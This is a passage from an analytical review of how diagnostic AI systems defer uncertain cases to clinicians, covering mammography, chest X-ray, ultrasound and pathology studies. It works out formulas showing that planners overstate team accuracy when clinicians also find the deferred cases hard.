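Errors that clinicians share with the AI matter for deferral only if the AI defers those cases. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, a 2025 study of skin tissue under the microscope, describes seven slides that a model misclassified. The model's confidence in the wrong answer ranged from 59.3% to 99.9%. A rule that deferred every slide with confidence below 90% would have deferred four of the seven. On each of those four, one to three of six specialists chose the same wrong answer as the model.

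The remaining three slides would have stayed with the model. On one, the model was 96.9% confident and half of the specialists agreed with it. On another, it was 99.7% confident and all six agreed, so the researchers suspected that the label was wrong. Studies of only the AI's errors count all such slides as hard cases, including those that clinicians would never receive and those that were mislabelled.

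Some studies divide cases by the certainty of the label rather than by the model's confidence. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) did this to compare two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, with three radiologists. This method can show whether a model's advantage depends on clear-cut cases, but it isn't a substitute for dividing cases by the model's confidence. For its analysis of mammograms, the paper simulated the human readers from the spread of the labels, so any link between their accuracy and the certainty of the labels was built in.

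### Cancers that readers missed

In the mammography study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), both AI models detected a smaller share of the cancers that two radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram than of the other cancers. For deferral, it is more useful to know how often radiologists had overlooked the cancers that an AI misses, which can be calculated from the models' detection rates and the share of all cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Radiologists had earlier overlooked about 35% of the cancers that the first model missed and 23% of those it detected. The figures for the second model are almost the same.

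Some of this overlap depended on how much the model had been trained on local images. Before the researchers trained it further on Australian mammograms, the first model found 68.5% of the overlooked cancers and 82.1% of a comparison group, cancers whose signs on the earlier mammogram were too faint to act on. After training, those figures rose to 82.8% and 90.1%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 14 points to 7, so roughly half of the apparent shared difficulty was a weakness of the model that more data could fix.

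The remaining half tracked radiologists' own difficulties. Among the overlooked cancers, the trained model found 86.3% of those whose position two radiologists had marked almost identically, and 78.6% of those on which their marks differed most. Size did not fully explain the model's results on the overlooked cancers, because it found a larger share, 88.2%, of tumours up to two centimetres across.

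Jiang and colleagues do not make clear whether the models read the earlier mammogram, on which radiologists had overlooked the tumour, or the later one, on which they found it. If the models read the later one, the tumour had had time to grow, and their success is weaker evidence about the images on which radiologists missed it.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, provide some evidence that AI and radiologists fail on different cancers. They selected 26 cancers on which an AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, while the 11 that radiologists missed had a median of 21 millimetres. Some of the large ones were probably lapses, which an AI need not share.

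In the same study, 14 other radiologists then rated the images. They called the AI-missed cancers very likely malignant in 19.5% of their ratings and the human-missed ones in 32.5%. This difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the cancers the AI missed were easy for people. The researchers chose only cancers on which the AI and the radiologists disagreed, so the study can't show how often the AI and every radiologist miss the same cancer.

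### From shared errors to deferred cases

A simple calculation connects the indirect evidence to the quantity a hospital needs. Let *a* be clinicians' accuracy on cases the AI gets right, and *b* their accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Suppose, for now, that these two figures are the same among deferred cases as among all cases. Then

h_all = m_all × a + (1 − m_all) × b

h_def = m_def × a + (1 − m_def) × b

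Subtracting the second line from the first gives

h_all − h_def = (a − b) × (m_all − m_def)

The fall in clinicians' accuracy equals the gap from the indirect studies multiplied by the fall in the AI's accuracy. In Michigan, the AI's accuracy fell by 25 points. With an equally selective deferral rule, the 16.6-point gap that Hou and colleagues found would mean a fall of about 4 points in clinicians' accuracy, and the 21-point gap that Solomon and colleagues found would mean a fall of about 5.

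This shows how much the method for choosing deferred cases matters. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), for instance, deferred 28 of 135 predictions, selected because the model averaged only 10% accuracy on them. A rule that uses only the model's confidence can't pick out errors as precisely, so it also defers many cases that the AI would have got right.

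The Michigan physicians' accuracy fell by 11 points, well above 4 or 5. For the formula to produce that fall, *a* would have to exceed *b* by about 44 points, which is more than the gap between the two extreme groups in the skin study. The most likely reason is that the assumption is wrong. When the AI gives a film a score of 0.48, it is largely luck whether the score lands on the correct side of 0.5. The films it gets right in this range are probably about as ambiguous as the ones it gets wrong, and clinicians find both hard.

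If so, the indirect studies underestimate the fall when a deferral rule selects ambiguous cases. They could also overestimate it. If an AI is unsure mainly because a scanner is unfamiliar, the cases it defers may be no harder than average for clinicians, and their accuracy might not fall at all. The Michigan figure is the better guide for ambiguous X-rays, but it comes from one hospital and one AI model, and doubtful labels may have inflated it.

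The table shows accuracy on the easier and harder cases in each study, except in the last row, which shows the share of cancers the two AI models detected.

| Study | Evidence | Easier cases | Harder cases | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farzaneh and colleagues, 2023 | Direct | X-rays the AI kept: 84% | X-rays the AI deferred: 70% | Other physicians' majority |
| Kernbach and colleagues, 2025 | Direct, ten predictions | No comparable figure | Least confident predictions: 2 of 10 | Scan after surgery |
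| Hou and colleagues, 2026 | Indirect | AI right: 55% | AI wrong: 39% | Camera examination, tissue tests for cancers |
| Solomon and colleagues, 2024 | Indirect | AI right: 45% | AI wrong: 24% | Labels of a public image collection |
| Cino and colleagues, 2026 | Indirect | All five networks right: 66% | All five networks wrong: 30% | Mostly tissue tests |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024 | Indirect | Other cancers: 90% and 87% | Cancers two radiologists overlooked: 83% and 80% | Tissue tests |

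## How much of the claimed benefit of human-AI teams is lost?

The average-accuracy assumption puts h_all where h_def belongs in the formula for combined accuracy. The AI's part of the formula stays the same, so the error comes entirely from the clinician's part:

predicted combined accuracy = (1 − d) × m_kept + d × h_all

overstatement = predicted − actual = d × (h_all − h_def)

The overstatement can also be written as a covariance. For each case, let R be 1 if the clinician is right and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the AI defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The average of R is h_all and the average of D is d. The product R × D is 1 only on deferred cases that the clinician gets right, so its average is d × h_def. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance:

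cov(R, D) = d × h_def − d × h_all = −d × (h_all − h_def)

The overstatement is therefore the negative of the covariance between "the clinician is right" and "the AI defers the case". It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if the AI tends to defer cases that clinicians get wrong. If the AI tends to defer cases that clinicians find easy, such as images from a scanner unfamiliar only to the AI, the overstatement is negative and the team does better than predicted.

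The overstatement also disappears when the AI defers no cases or all of them. A planner who checks the prediction against the AI alone and the clinician alone will therefore find it correct, but it will be wrong when the AI defers only some cases, as it would in a working team.

### Half of the Michigan gain

In the Michigan study of ARDS, the AI alone scored 0.847 and the physicians alone scored 0.808. The overstatement is 0.208 × (0.808 − 0.698), or about 0.023.

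| | Combined accuracy | Gain over the AI alone | Gain over physicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from average accuracy | 0.891 | 0.044 | 0.083 |
| Measured | 0.869 | 0.022 | 0.061 |

The human-AI team loses half of its predicted gain over the AI alone, but only about a quarter of its predicted gain over the physicians alone. The first figure matters to a hospital that could let the AI decide every film, and the second to a hospital where physicians now read them all.

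The team loses a share of its gain over the AI equal to (h_all − h_def) / (h_all − m_def), which here is 0.110 / 0.212, or 52%. The deferral rate cancels out. The estimate is imprecise. The loss would be about a fifth if physicians' true accuracy on deferred films were at the top of its confidence interval (0.767), and nearly nine-tenths if it were at the bottom (0.623).

A little shared difficulty is enough to cause this loss. The correlation between physicians being right and the AI deferring is only −0.14.

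The overstatement would also have distorted the choice between designs. Farzaneh and colleagues tested a design in which physicians read every film and a weighted average combined their ratings with the AI's, and it scored 0.871. Deferral's predicted score of 0.891 makes it look two points better, but its measured score of 0.869 was about the same. The case for deferral in Michigan is therefore that physicians did not have to read 79% of the films.

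Even the remaining gain is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for deferral (0.835 to 0.903) and for the AI alone (0.806 to 0.887) overlap widely. Eight of the nine physicians did better with deferral than alone, though the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

### The break-even condition

A gain remains in Michigan because the AI's accuracy fell by 25 points on the deferred films, while the physicians' fell by 11. The AI therefore went from about 4 points ahead of the physicians on all films to 10 points behind them on the ones it deferred.

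The AI's low accuracy on the deferred films was predictable. Calibrated scores behave like probabilities, so answering "disease" at a score of 0.6 is right 60% of the time. The Michigan rule deferred films with scores between 0.357 and 0.643, so a calibrated model should be right on 50% to 64% of them. The measured accuracy was 59.6%.

Deferral beats the AI alone only if h_def is greater than m_def. Physicians who do much worse than usual on deferred cases can still meet this break-even condition. But a planner who relies on average accuracy checks whether h_all is greater than m_def, which is a much easier test. If the Michigan physicians had scored 0.55 on the deferred films, with the same overall average, deferral would have cut accuracy to about 0.837, below that of the AI alone, while the planner would still have predicted 0.891.

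The assumption can also lead planners to defer too many cases. In this invented example, both the AI and the clinician become more accurate as the AI's certainty rises, but the AI improves faster:

| AI's certainty | Share of cases | AI is right | Clinician is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 55% | 65% |
| Low | 10% | 65% | 70% |
| Medium | 10% | 76% | 73% |
| Fairly high | 10% | 80% | 76% |
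| High | 60% | 96% | 88% |
| All cases | 100% | 85.2% | 81.2% |

The clinician does better than the AI only in the first two groups, so the best deferral rate is 20%. A planner who expects the clinician to be 81.2% accurate in every group will defer the first four, because the AI scores below 81.2% on each of them.

| Deferral rate | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
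| 10% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| 40% | 90.1% | 86.0% |
| 100% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The planner's choice doubles the clinician's workload compared with the best deferral rate and makes the team slightly less accurate. If the AI were so weak that clinicians beat it even on fairly easy cases, the planner would instead defer too few, because the point where the AI and clinicians are equally accurate would lie among cases that clinicians find easier than average.

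### Joint risk-coverage curves

Drawn as a graph of errors against coverage, the last column of that table is a joint risk-coverage curve. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, proposed it to replace measures that ignore what happens to a case after the AI declines it. In the notation used here,

joint risk = (1 − d) × (1 − m_kept) + d × (1 − h_def)

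The two terms are the AI's errors and the doctors' errors, each as a share of all cases. At full coverage the curve equals the AI's error rate, and at zero coverage it equals the doctors' error rate. If the certainty score is useless and cases are deferred at random, the curve is a straight line between these two points. With a good score, the curve dips below that line, and its lowest point marks the best deferral rate. If the curve left out the doctors' errors, deferring every case would look best, because the AI would then make no errors.

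Konuk and colleagues applied this to ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The task was to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, with tissue diagnosis as the reference standard. Sixty-six doctors, half of them experts, assessed the images. The researchers drew one doctor at random for each case, so the curve describes a typical reader.

Doctors made more errors as the model's certainty fell, but their errors rose more slowly than the model's, and below a certain level of certainty they did better than the model. The evidence is a graph, and one reviewer complained that the paper didn't explain where the graph came from. The main doubt about the Michigan result, that the physicians' own majority decided which answers were correct, does not apply here because the reference standard came from tissue.

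The researchers tried seven kinds of model, and with each one the team could beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The best deferral rate varied greatly between models (40% of cases for one, 5% for another), but some of this variation may be noise because the test set for familiar hospitals had only 278 patients. Picking the best deferral rate from the test results also slightly overstates the team's performance, although thresholds chosen on separate patients from the same hospitals did almost as well.

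Those thresholds transferred poorly to two hospitals that had supplied no training data. Konuk and colleagues told their reviewers that the best deferral rate was higher there, and the old threshold sent the doctors too few cases. The team still beat both the AI alone and the doctors alone. The mismatch was smaller on 15 unfamiliar ultrasound devices. With doctors reading a quarter of those cases, the team's F1 score, which balances finding cancers against raising false alarms, was about 4% higher than that of the AI or the doctors alone. The researchers recommend resetting the threshold using a small set of local cases and local doctors' readings.

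The best deferral rate also depends on how good the model is. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same patients, tested a newer type of network only on hospitals it had not trained on. The network's F1 score was 83.5%, compared with 79.5% for experts. The researchers then simulated an expert and the AI reading each case separately, with a second expert settling disagreements, and the score was 83.6%, practically the same as the AI alone. This suggests that a stronger model leaves fewer cases on which a doctor can improve the result, although the simulation did not use the AI's certainty to decide which cases to defer.

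### German breast screening

Leibig and colleagues tested deferral on a much larger scale, using mammograms from 2,793 women with cancer and 80,058 without at two outside sites. Deferral raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) by 1.0 points compared with a single radiologist. On other women from the six sites that had supplied training data, the gains were 4.0 and 0.5 points.

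These results are based on recorded decisions, so they don't need to be reduced to correct for overstatement. On deferred exams, the same recorded decision counts for both the team and the radiologist, so the team's entire gain over the radiologist comes from exams that the AI kept.

The 5.2-point gain in sensitivity over the AI alone (89.8% against 84.6%) depends on how radiologists read the deferred exams, and the choice of data makes them look more accurate than they are. The study included only cancers found by screening, so it left out any that both radiologists reading the exam had missed. When the AI defers one of these missed cancers, the radiologists' recorded decision is always wrong, whereas the AI alone might have flagged it.

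To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that screening missed 10 cancers for every 100 it found. Suppose also that the AI alone would flag three of the ten, but under deferral would confidently flag only one and pass some of the others to radiologists, who would miss them. The AI alone would then find 87.6 of the 110 cancers and the team 90.8, so the team's gain over the AI would fall from 5.2 percentage points to 2.9. Its gain over the radiologist is less likely to shrink, since the radiologist found none of the ten.

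The simulation also assumed that radiologists accept every confident AI decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version of the same software, used to screen German women between 2021 and 2023. The software showed a warning when a radiologist cleared an exam that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted slightly under half of the warnings (1,077 of 2,233). The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

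In that study, screening with AI found 17.6% more cancers per woman than screening without it. This is stronger evidence for the software than for deferral, because radiologists still read every exam. They also chose when to use the AI, and the researchers had to correct for that statistically. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the 2022 study, and both studies had authors who worked for Vara.

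*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch simulation in which AI decided 38% of exams and two radiologists read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' work while producing nearly the same results. It found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam, and recalled almost the same number of women for further tests. The study included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers.

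### When the disease rate changes

Deferral can change how common a disease is among the cases that clinicians read. Let *p* be the share of patients who have it. Then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Even if clinicians' ability to recognise disease (sensitivity) and its absence (specificity) stays the same, their accuracy moves towards sensitivity as *p* rises and towards specificity as *p* falls. In breast screening, where *p* is well below 1%, accuracy nearly equals specificity, so a reader who called every woman healthy would be more than 99% accurate.

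But sensitivity and specificity often change too, which medical researchers call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, 2016) explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

The German data make it possible to see what happens to radiologists. The software tagged exams as normal even in the comparison group, whose radiologists did not use the AI viewer. If the AI had decided those exams and deferred the rest, radiologists would have received the group in the last column. These figures follow from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues published:

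| | All exams | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 201,079 | 107,164 | 93,915 |
| Detected cancers per 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Women without detected cancer whom a radiologist flagged | 10.4% | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Flagged exams that proved to be cancer | 5.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Cancer is twice as common among the exams that radiologists would still read, and a flag is more likely to be right. But specificity falls from 89.6% to 83.4% because this group excludes the women who are easiest to clear. These figures count an exam as flagged if either of its two readers flags it.

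Sensitivity would barely change. About 98% of the detected cancers are in the last column, so radiologists' sensitivity there must be close to their overall sensitivity. The overstatement therefore has to be calculated separately for sensitivity, using the deferral rate among people with the disease, and for specificity, using the rate among people without it.

About half of the predicted gain in specificity is also lost. The AI would have kept 53.6% of the women without detected cancer and cleared them all. If radiologists had matched their average specificity of 89.6% on the rest, the combined specificity would have been 95.2%, a gain of 5.6 points over radiologists alone. With their actual specificity of 83.4% on those women, it is 92.3%, a gain of 2.7 points. These figures count flags at the first reading, and a later meeting of radiologists overturned many of them. Some radiologists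 in this group had probably also seen the "normal" tag in their worklist, which may have widened the gap.

A rule with two thresholds also removes the exams that the AI confidently considers cancer, which pulls the disease rate back down. In the Dutch study, the rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among uncertain exams and 9.8 among certain ones. Leibig and colleagues also report that the rate among their deferred exams was similar to that of the whole population. A similar rate is little evidence of how difficult the exams are, because removing both the obvious cancers and the obviously healthy women can leave the rate unchanged while sensitivity and specificity both fall.

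### Formal conditions for complementarity

Two papers from 2026 treat the general question of when a person and an AI together can beat both. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider a yes-or-no diagnosis on which the clinician and the AI each give an answer before someone makes a final decision. They assume that the final decision follows the shared answer whenever the two agree. Complementarity then requires two things, and the two together guarantee it:

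- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the clinician against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when it follows the AI against the clinician, the clinician is wrong more often than right.

The paper is about combining two answers, but its theorem also applies to deferral if the clinician's answer is an unaided read. Under deferral, the final decision follows the clinician on deferred cases and the AI on kept ones. On deferred cases where both are right or both are wrong, it makes no difference who decides. The gap between h_def and m_def therefore comes only from disagreements, and human correction holds exactly when h_def is greater than m_def, which is the break-even condition. Likewise, algorithmic correction holds exactly when m_kept is greater than h_kept.

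If the AI is more accurate overall, as in Michigan, human correction alone is enough. This is because an AI that is less accurate than the clinician on the deferred cases can be more accurate overall only if it is more accurate on the kept ones.

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. The combination did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in three of the seven. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' corrections did not improve on it. For example, when radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer against the AI's, the AI was right 238 times and wrong 202 times. Their final decisions were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Five of the seven data sets used a simulated AI,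 and none involved deferral, so three successes out of seven is weak evidence of how often deferral works.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines what an AI adds as the value of its information and the clinician's together, minus the value of what the clinician already knows. An accurate AI can therefore add almost nothing if it relies on the same evidence as the clinician. In the paper's model, clinicians who see the AI's advice treat it as independent confirmation, so they count the shared evidence twice. If the overlap is large enough, advice never helps, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the clinician alone to the AI alone. Deferral avoids this double counting when clinicians don't see the AI's answer.

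Amin and colleagues also cite a 2025 theorem by Peng and colleagues, which shows that, except under restrictive conditions, a combination can't be guaranteed to do better than each party alone without data on how the two parties' answers vary together. For example, given the Michigan averages of 0.808 for physicians and 0.847 for the AI, a team could do better than both or worse than the AI, depending on which films the physicians get wrong.

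## Does being told that the AI deferred change how clinicians decide?

Unaided reads can't show what clinicians do once they know that the AI deferred a case, as they usually will in a hospital that uses deferral. Their accuracy can then differ from their overall average for two reasons. Deferred cases are harder, and clinicians may decide differently because they know that the AI gave no answer. If h_told is their accuracy on deferred cases when they know this, then

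h_all − h_told = (h_all − h_def) + (h_def − h_told)

The first bracket is the effect of difficulty and the second is the effect of the deferral message. Comparing deferred cases with kept ones can't isolate the effect of the message, because the cases differ. Isolating it requires having clinicians read the same cases with and without the message, with no AI prediction shown in either condition.

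Researchers often assume that the second bracket is zero, or replace the clinician with a set of rules. For example, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) tested a way to hide an AI's poor predictions in emergency triage, but it simulated the clinicians' responses and left the effect on real users' trust for later work.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

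Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption in 2025, in a preregistered online experiment with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients. About a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and nearly all the rest were physicians. Each clinician worked through nine cases from a set of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they rated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the failure, and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's medical record to set the reference standard.

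Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI tool scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a version that withheld certain scores and displayed a notice that the tool was deferring to them. Clinicians in the second group could not continue until they had picked the correct meaning of this notice from three options. The correct answer was that, according to the tool, the patient might or might not have the condition, and that clinicians should judge for themselves.

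The researchers withheld 28 of the 135 predictions. They picked these by hand, based on where they knew the model was wrong rather than on how uncertain it was. This kept the flaws of any particular deferral rule from affecting the experiment.

On those 28 predictions, the clinicians did as follows (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
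|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Withholding the wrong predictions recovered most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis and less than half of it in treatment. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Compared with having no AI, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. The 35% increase is the rise from 31% to 42% in the table, or 11 more missed treatments for every 100 that patients needed.

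The intervals are wide because the results come from 28 predictions about 23 patients. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

The study also allows a rough split between the effects of case difficulty and the deferral message. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 80% of the conditions correctly where the model was right and 66% where it was wrong, or about 77% overall. Difficulty therefore lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the deferral message lowered it by about 2. For treatment, the same calculation gives 11 points for difficulty and 7 for the message.

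Even a small effect from knowing about the deferral can matter to a team. In Michigan, deferral improved on the AI alone only because the physicians outperformed it by about 10 points on the deferred films. If knowing about the deferral had lowered their performance by 2 points, a fifth of the gain would have disappeared, and a 7-point drop would have removed about two-thirds of it.

### Why clinicians might miss more

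Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all passed the check that they understood the notice. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes a similar tendency called "AI omission trust", in which clinicians are reassured by the absence of an alert, especially if they trust the system more. The paper proposes this as theory and does not test it.

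A clinician who mistakes a deferral for a negative result would underestimate the chance of disease. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and an AI flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. If the absence of a flag means that the AI found nothing, fewer than 5% of unflagged patients have pneumonia, so reassurance is justified. If it means that the AI deferred because its score was near the middle, and the scores are calibrated, about half of those patients have it. In Michigan, where the AI deferred films with middling scores, only 21% of all the films showed ARDS, so a physician who knew the rule should have become *more* suspicious of ARDS on hearing that the AI had deferred.

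Jabbour and colleagues' other explanation is that conditions with a score may come to mind more easily than one without. This could happen in their study because the tool deferred on single conditions, so a clinician might see high scores for heart failure and COPD next to a blank for pneumonia. If this explanation is right, the extra misses might not occur when an AI defers the whole case and shows no scores.

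This also means that the experiment falls short of the ideal comparison. Clinicians in the deferral group saw the notice and some of the model's other predictions, while in the first three cases they saw neither. The researchers randomised whether clinicians saw the wrong predictions or had them withheld, but the cases without AI always came first. If clinicians grew tired or hasty during the survey, which took a median of about 20 minutes, the effect would be wrongly attributed to the AI. Missed treatments were equally common in both AI groups, which is consistent with fatigue or haste. However, missed treatments did not increase in the later cases for conditions that the model got right, although clinicians had correct predictions to help them with those conditions.

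Experience with decision support tools may help, though the evidence is exploratory. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. The 78 experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. Clinicians in the deferral group rated the cases as slightly harder than they did without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4), so at least some of them seem to have taken the deferral notice as a sign that the case was difficult.

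Showing clinicians the wrong predictions could still be worse than telling them that the AI deferred. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The deferral message lowers accuracy by only a few points.

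### Wildlife photographs

An older experiment outside medicine comes closer to the ideal comparison, and it found that the message helped. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, recruited 198 people online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Wind or heat often sets off the cameras, and an animal may be a speck on the horizon.

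All 80 photographs were ones that an AI had deferred, though the participants did not know that. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. Accuracy was as follows (the figures in the last column follow from the published averages):

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
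| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

Being told only that the AI had deferred raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, a statistically significant gain. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long anyone looked. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy because people followed it more when it was wrong. The deferral message also seemed to help the two experts who took the survey, both of whom had worked with the Serengeti photographs.

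The 58.4% accuracy on deferred photographs is not comparable with the 96.1% that the paper reports for individual people on the photographs used to tune the deferral rule, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure how much accuracy falls on deferred cases. The tuning set included all the easy photographs, while the AI deferred only about 1% of photographs. The researchers then chose 80 of the deferred photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, with equal numbers showing animals and no animals. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred.

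That balancing makes the sample harder for people too. When they could not see the AI's prediction, they scored 66.3% on the photographs it got right and 50.5% on the others. But restoring the natural mix would raise their score by only about one point. A bigger problem is that the 96.1% comes from volunteers on a wildlife project and the 58.4% from paid participants who had just learned the task. Some of the difference is surely due to difficulty, but the study doesn't show how much. The comparison between messages doesn't have this problem, because the same people judged photographs from the same set of 80 under all four messages.

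Any explanation for why the message helped here and perhaps did harm in the hospital cases is a guess, because the people and the tasks differ in so many ways. One plausible reason is that each photograph posed a single question, which the AI either answered or did not, and people had no list of other findings to distract them. Participants also saw deferred and unmarked photographs in the same session, so the message showed them where extra effort might help. It cannot do this for a radiologist whose entire worklist consists of deferred cases.

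Deferral could also change what people do with the predictions they still receive. In a preregistered experiment on personal finance decisions, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes abstained at random. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while other participants tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so differences in its quality can't explain these results. This would matter for clinicians only if the system shows them some of its predictions, and they may not react as people choosing investments do.

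### A worklist with only deferred cases

So far, clinicians have been told of a deferral for one or two cases at a time. A clinician who spends the whole day on deferred cases also sees a different mix of diseases, needs more time for each patient and gets less practice with easy cases.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral rules on chest X-rays for the task of spotting a collapsed lung. About 3% of the training films showed one. When the rules deferred about a tenth of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If 3% of a hospital's films showed the condition, roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred films would show it.

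Psychologists have found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, typically when at most one item in ten contains one. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found this "prevalence effect" in trained airport screeners and in radiologists reading screening mammograms, but it has not been tested with deferral. By itself, the effect suggests that clinicians should miss disease less often among deferred cases, because disease is more common there. The benefit may be small in breast screening. In the German programme, removing the exams that the AI tagged as normal would have doubled the rate of detected cancers, but only to 12.5 per 1,000.

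Pesenti and colleagues found a different effect in their own experiment. They asked 226 people without special training to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Smooth galaxies made up half of the pictures for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They recognised 62% of the smooth galaxies when most were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were.

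The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and became uneasy about giving the same answer repeatedly, like students who distrust a run of "B" answers in a multiple-choice test. Participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched after a long run of one answer. This analysis was exploratory, but the overall pattern was clear.

The participants' ability to tell the galaxies apart seems to have changed little. The group that saw mostly smooth galaxies was 62% accurate on smooth ones and 86% accurate on non-smooth ones, an average of 74%, compared with 75% in the balanced group. But participants changed how readily they gave each answer, which produced more errors on the kind that made up nine-tenths of the pictures. Whether clinicians would do the same is unknown. Clinicians expect disease to be rare on an ordinary list, while the participants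 had seen six examples of each kind and received no feedback. Telling clinicians the disease rate among deferred cases might help them avoid the problem, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven.

In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, which timed radiologists at work, those using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The AI tagged 56.7% of all exams as normal. If nobody had to read those, the number of exams to read would fall by 57%, but reading time would fall by only about 43%.

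If a hospital cut its radiologists' hours in proportion to the drop in exams, they would have about 51 seconds for exams that now take 67. The study did not test how this would affect accuracy. The times may also reflect more than difficulty, because radiologists could see the "normal" tag and may have hurried through exams that had it.

Radiologists reorganised their work around the tag in other ways. Some went through all the "normal" exams in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They had practical reasons. For example, the AI viewer lacked a zoom function at first, and the old software made it easier to share annotations with colleagues. Still, these radiologists were treating exams differently in routine practice because of how the AI had sorted them, before reading them.

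The evidence on fatigue is much weaker. Accuracy in the galaxy experiment stayed level over the 150 pictures, but the task was undemanding and the researchers had kept the session short to avoid tiring people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* assumed weekly fatigue in its simulation, so it can't show how much clinicians actually tire.

Harder work may not always be more discouraging, at least for a while. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on items an AI had deferred than when they worked on a random selection.

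Nash and colleagues predict that radiologists may lose their sense of what a normal film looks like. This is reasonable, because recognising a faint abnormality depends partly on knowing how much healthy lungs vary, and a radiologist who reads only deferred films sees few plainly healthy ones. Any such loss would probably build up over months or years. The experiments by Jabbour, Bondi and Pesenti each took place in a single online session, so they could not have detected it.

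## Which cases should be deferred if clinicians also find some of them hard?

To get as many cases right as possible, an AI should defer a case whenever the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right about it. If m(x) is the AI's chance of being right on case *x* and h(x) is the clinician's, the rule is

defer case x if h(x) > m(x)

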